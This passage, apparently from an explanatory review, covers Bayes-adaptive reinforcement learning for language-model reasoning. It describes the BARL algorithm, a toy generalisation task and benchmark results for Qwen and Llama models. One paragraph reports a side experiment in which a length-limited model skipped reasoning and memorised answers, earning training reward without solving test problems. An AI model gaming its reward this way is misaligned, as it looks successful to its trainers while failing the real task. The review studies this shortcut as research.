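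*MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against other agents. It trains a model over a sequence of episodes against the same opponent and bases the reward on the final episode, so the model can use earlier ones to gather information.

### Training against several possible answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, apply the Bayesian argument to reasoning within a single response, and cite the epistemic POMDP as a source. Their algorithm, BARL (Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning), samples five solutions to each training problem. It treats their final answers, together with the correct one, as hypotheses about which answer earns the reward. The value of a reasoning step is then a weighted average over these hypotheses, where hypothesis i has a weight proportional to

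(the model's current probability for answer i) × exp(−β × total reward mismatch so far).

The mismatch is the difference between the rewards observed during the solution and those that hypothesis i predicts, and β sets how quickly a mismatch counts against the hypothesis. The model therefore learns to move away from an answer that seemed likely at first when the evidence is against it.

Zhang and colleagues first tested this in a toy task where a small network had to write the symbol in its prompt three times. The symbol was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. With standard training, the network memorized 000 and 111 and failed on the new symbol, while with BARL it learned to try one triplet after another until it found the right one. But the researchers had included 222 among BARL's hypotheses, so the network trained with a prior that already covered the test.

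The gains in mathematics were small. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks over three training runs, with one answer per problem. The middle column gives results for a standard algorithm that, like BARL, also rewards steps that make the correct answer more likely.

| Starting model | GRPO | With progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
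| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

Most of the gain over GRPO in the two Qwen models came with the progress reward. The Bayesian weighting added less than a point in all three models. BARL also needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO to solve problems. Nobody told the models that an answer was wrong, so these results don't show whether BARL reduces repeated answers after a failure.

The proof of BARL's advantage has a similar limit, because it assumes that the agent observes the reward as soon as it reaches each candidate answer. A model working on a new mathematics problem doesn't see this reward, so it has to judge from its own reasoning when to change course.

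One of Zhang and colleagues' side experiments is closer to the zookeeper example. They limited GRPO to responses of 32 tokens, and the model learned to skip its reasoning and write only the final answer. Over several passes through the training problems, it matched the training accuracy of ordinary GRPO, but it did much worse on the test problems. A model that had memorized the answers could earn as much training reward as one that reasoned.

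### What pretraining and context change

Unlike a Procgen agent, which starts with a randomly initialized network and learns about mazes from 200 levels, a language model starts with a broad prior from pretraining. This prior is why the original models in the study by Yue and colleagues could eventually solve so many problems. Ni and colleagues suggest using pretrained models as the prior in Bayesian methods, but warn that later training on examples or rewards can shrink the range of behavior that pretraining provides.

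This prior is hard to examine. *ECHO* (2026), a paper on training language agents to gather information, points out that pretraining makes an agent's posterior difficult to inspect at each step. Researchers can't list the possible answers to an open-ended problem and their probabilities, as they can for the clothing task, so they can't tell how far a model falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy.

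Language models also have a memory that DQN lacked, because their context window (the text a model can take as input) holds earlier answers and feedback. But the experiments by Chen and colleagues show that having a failed answer in the context can make a model more likely to repeat the mistake.
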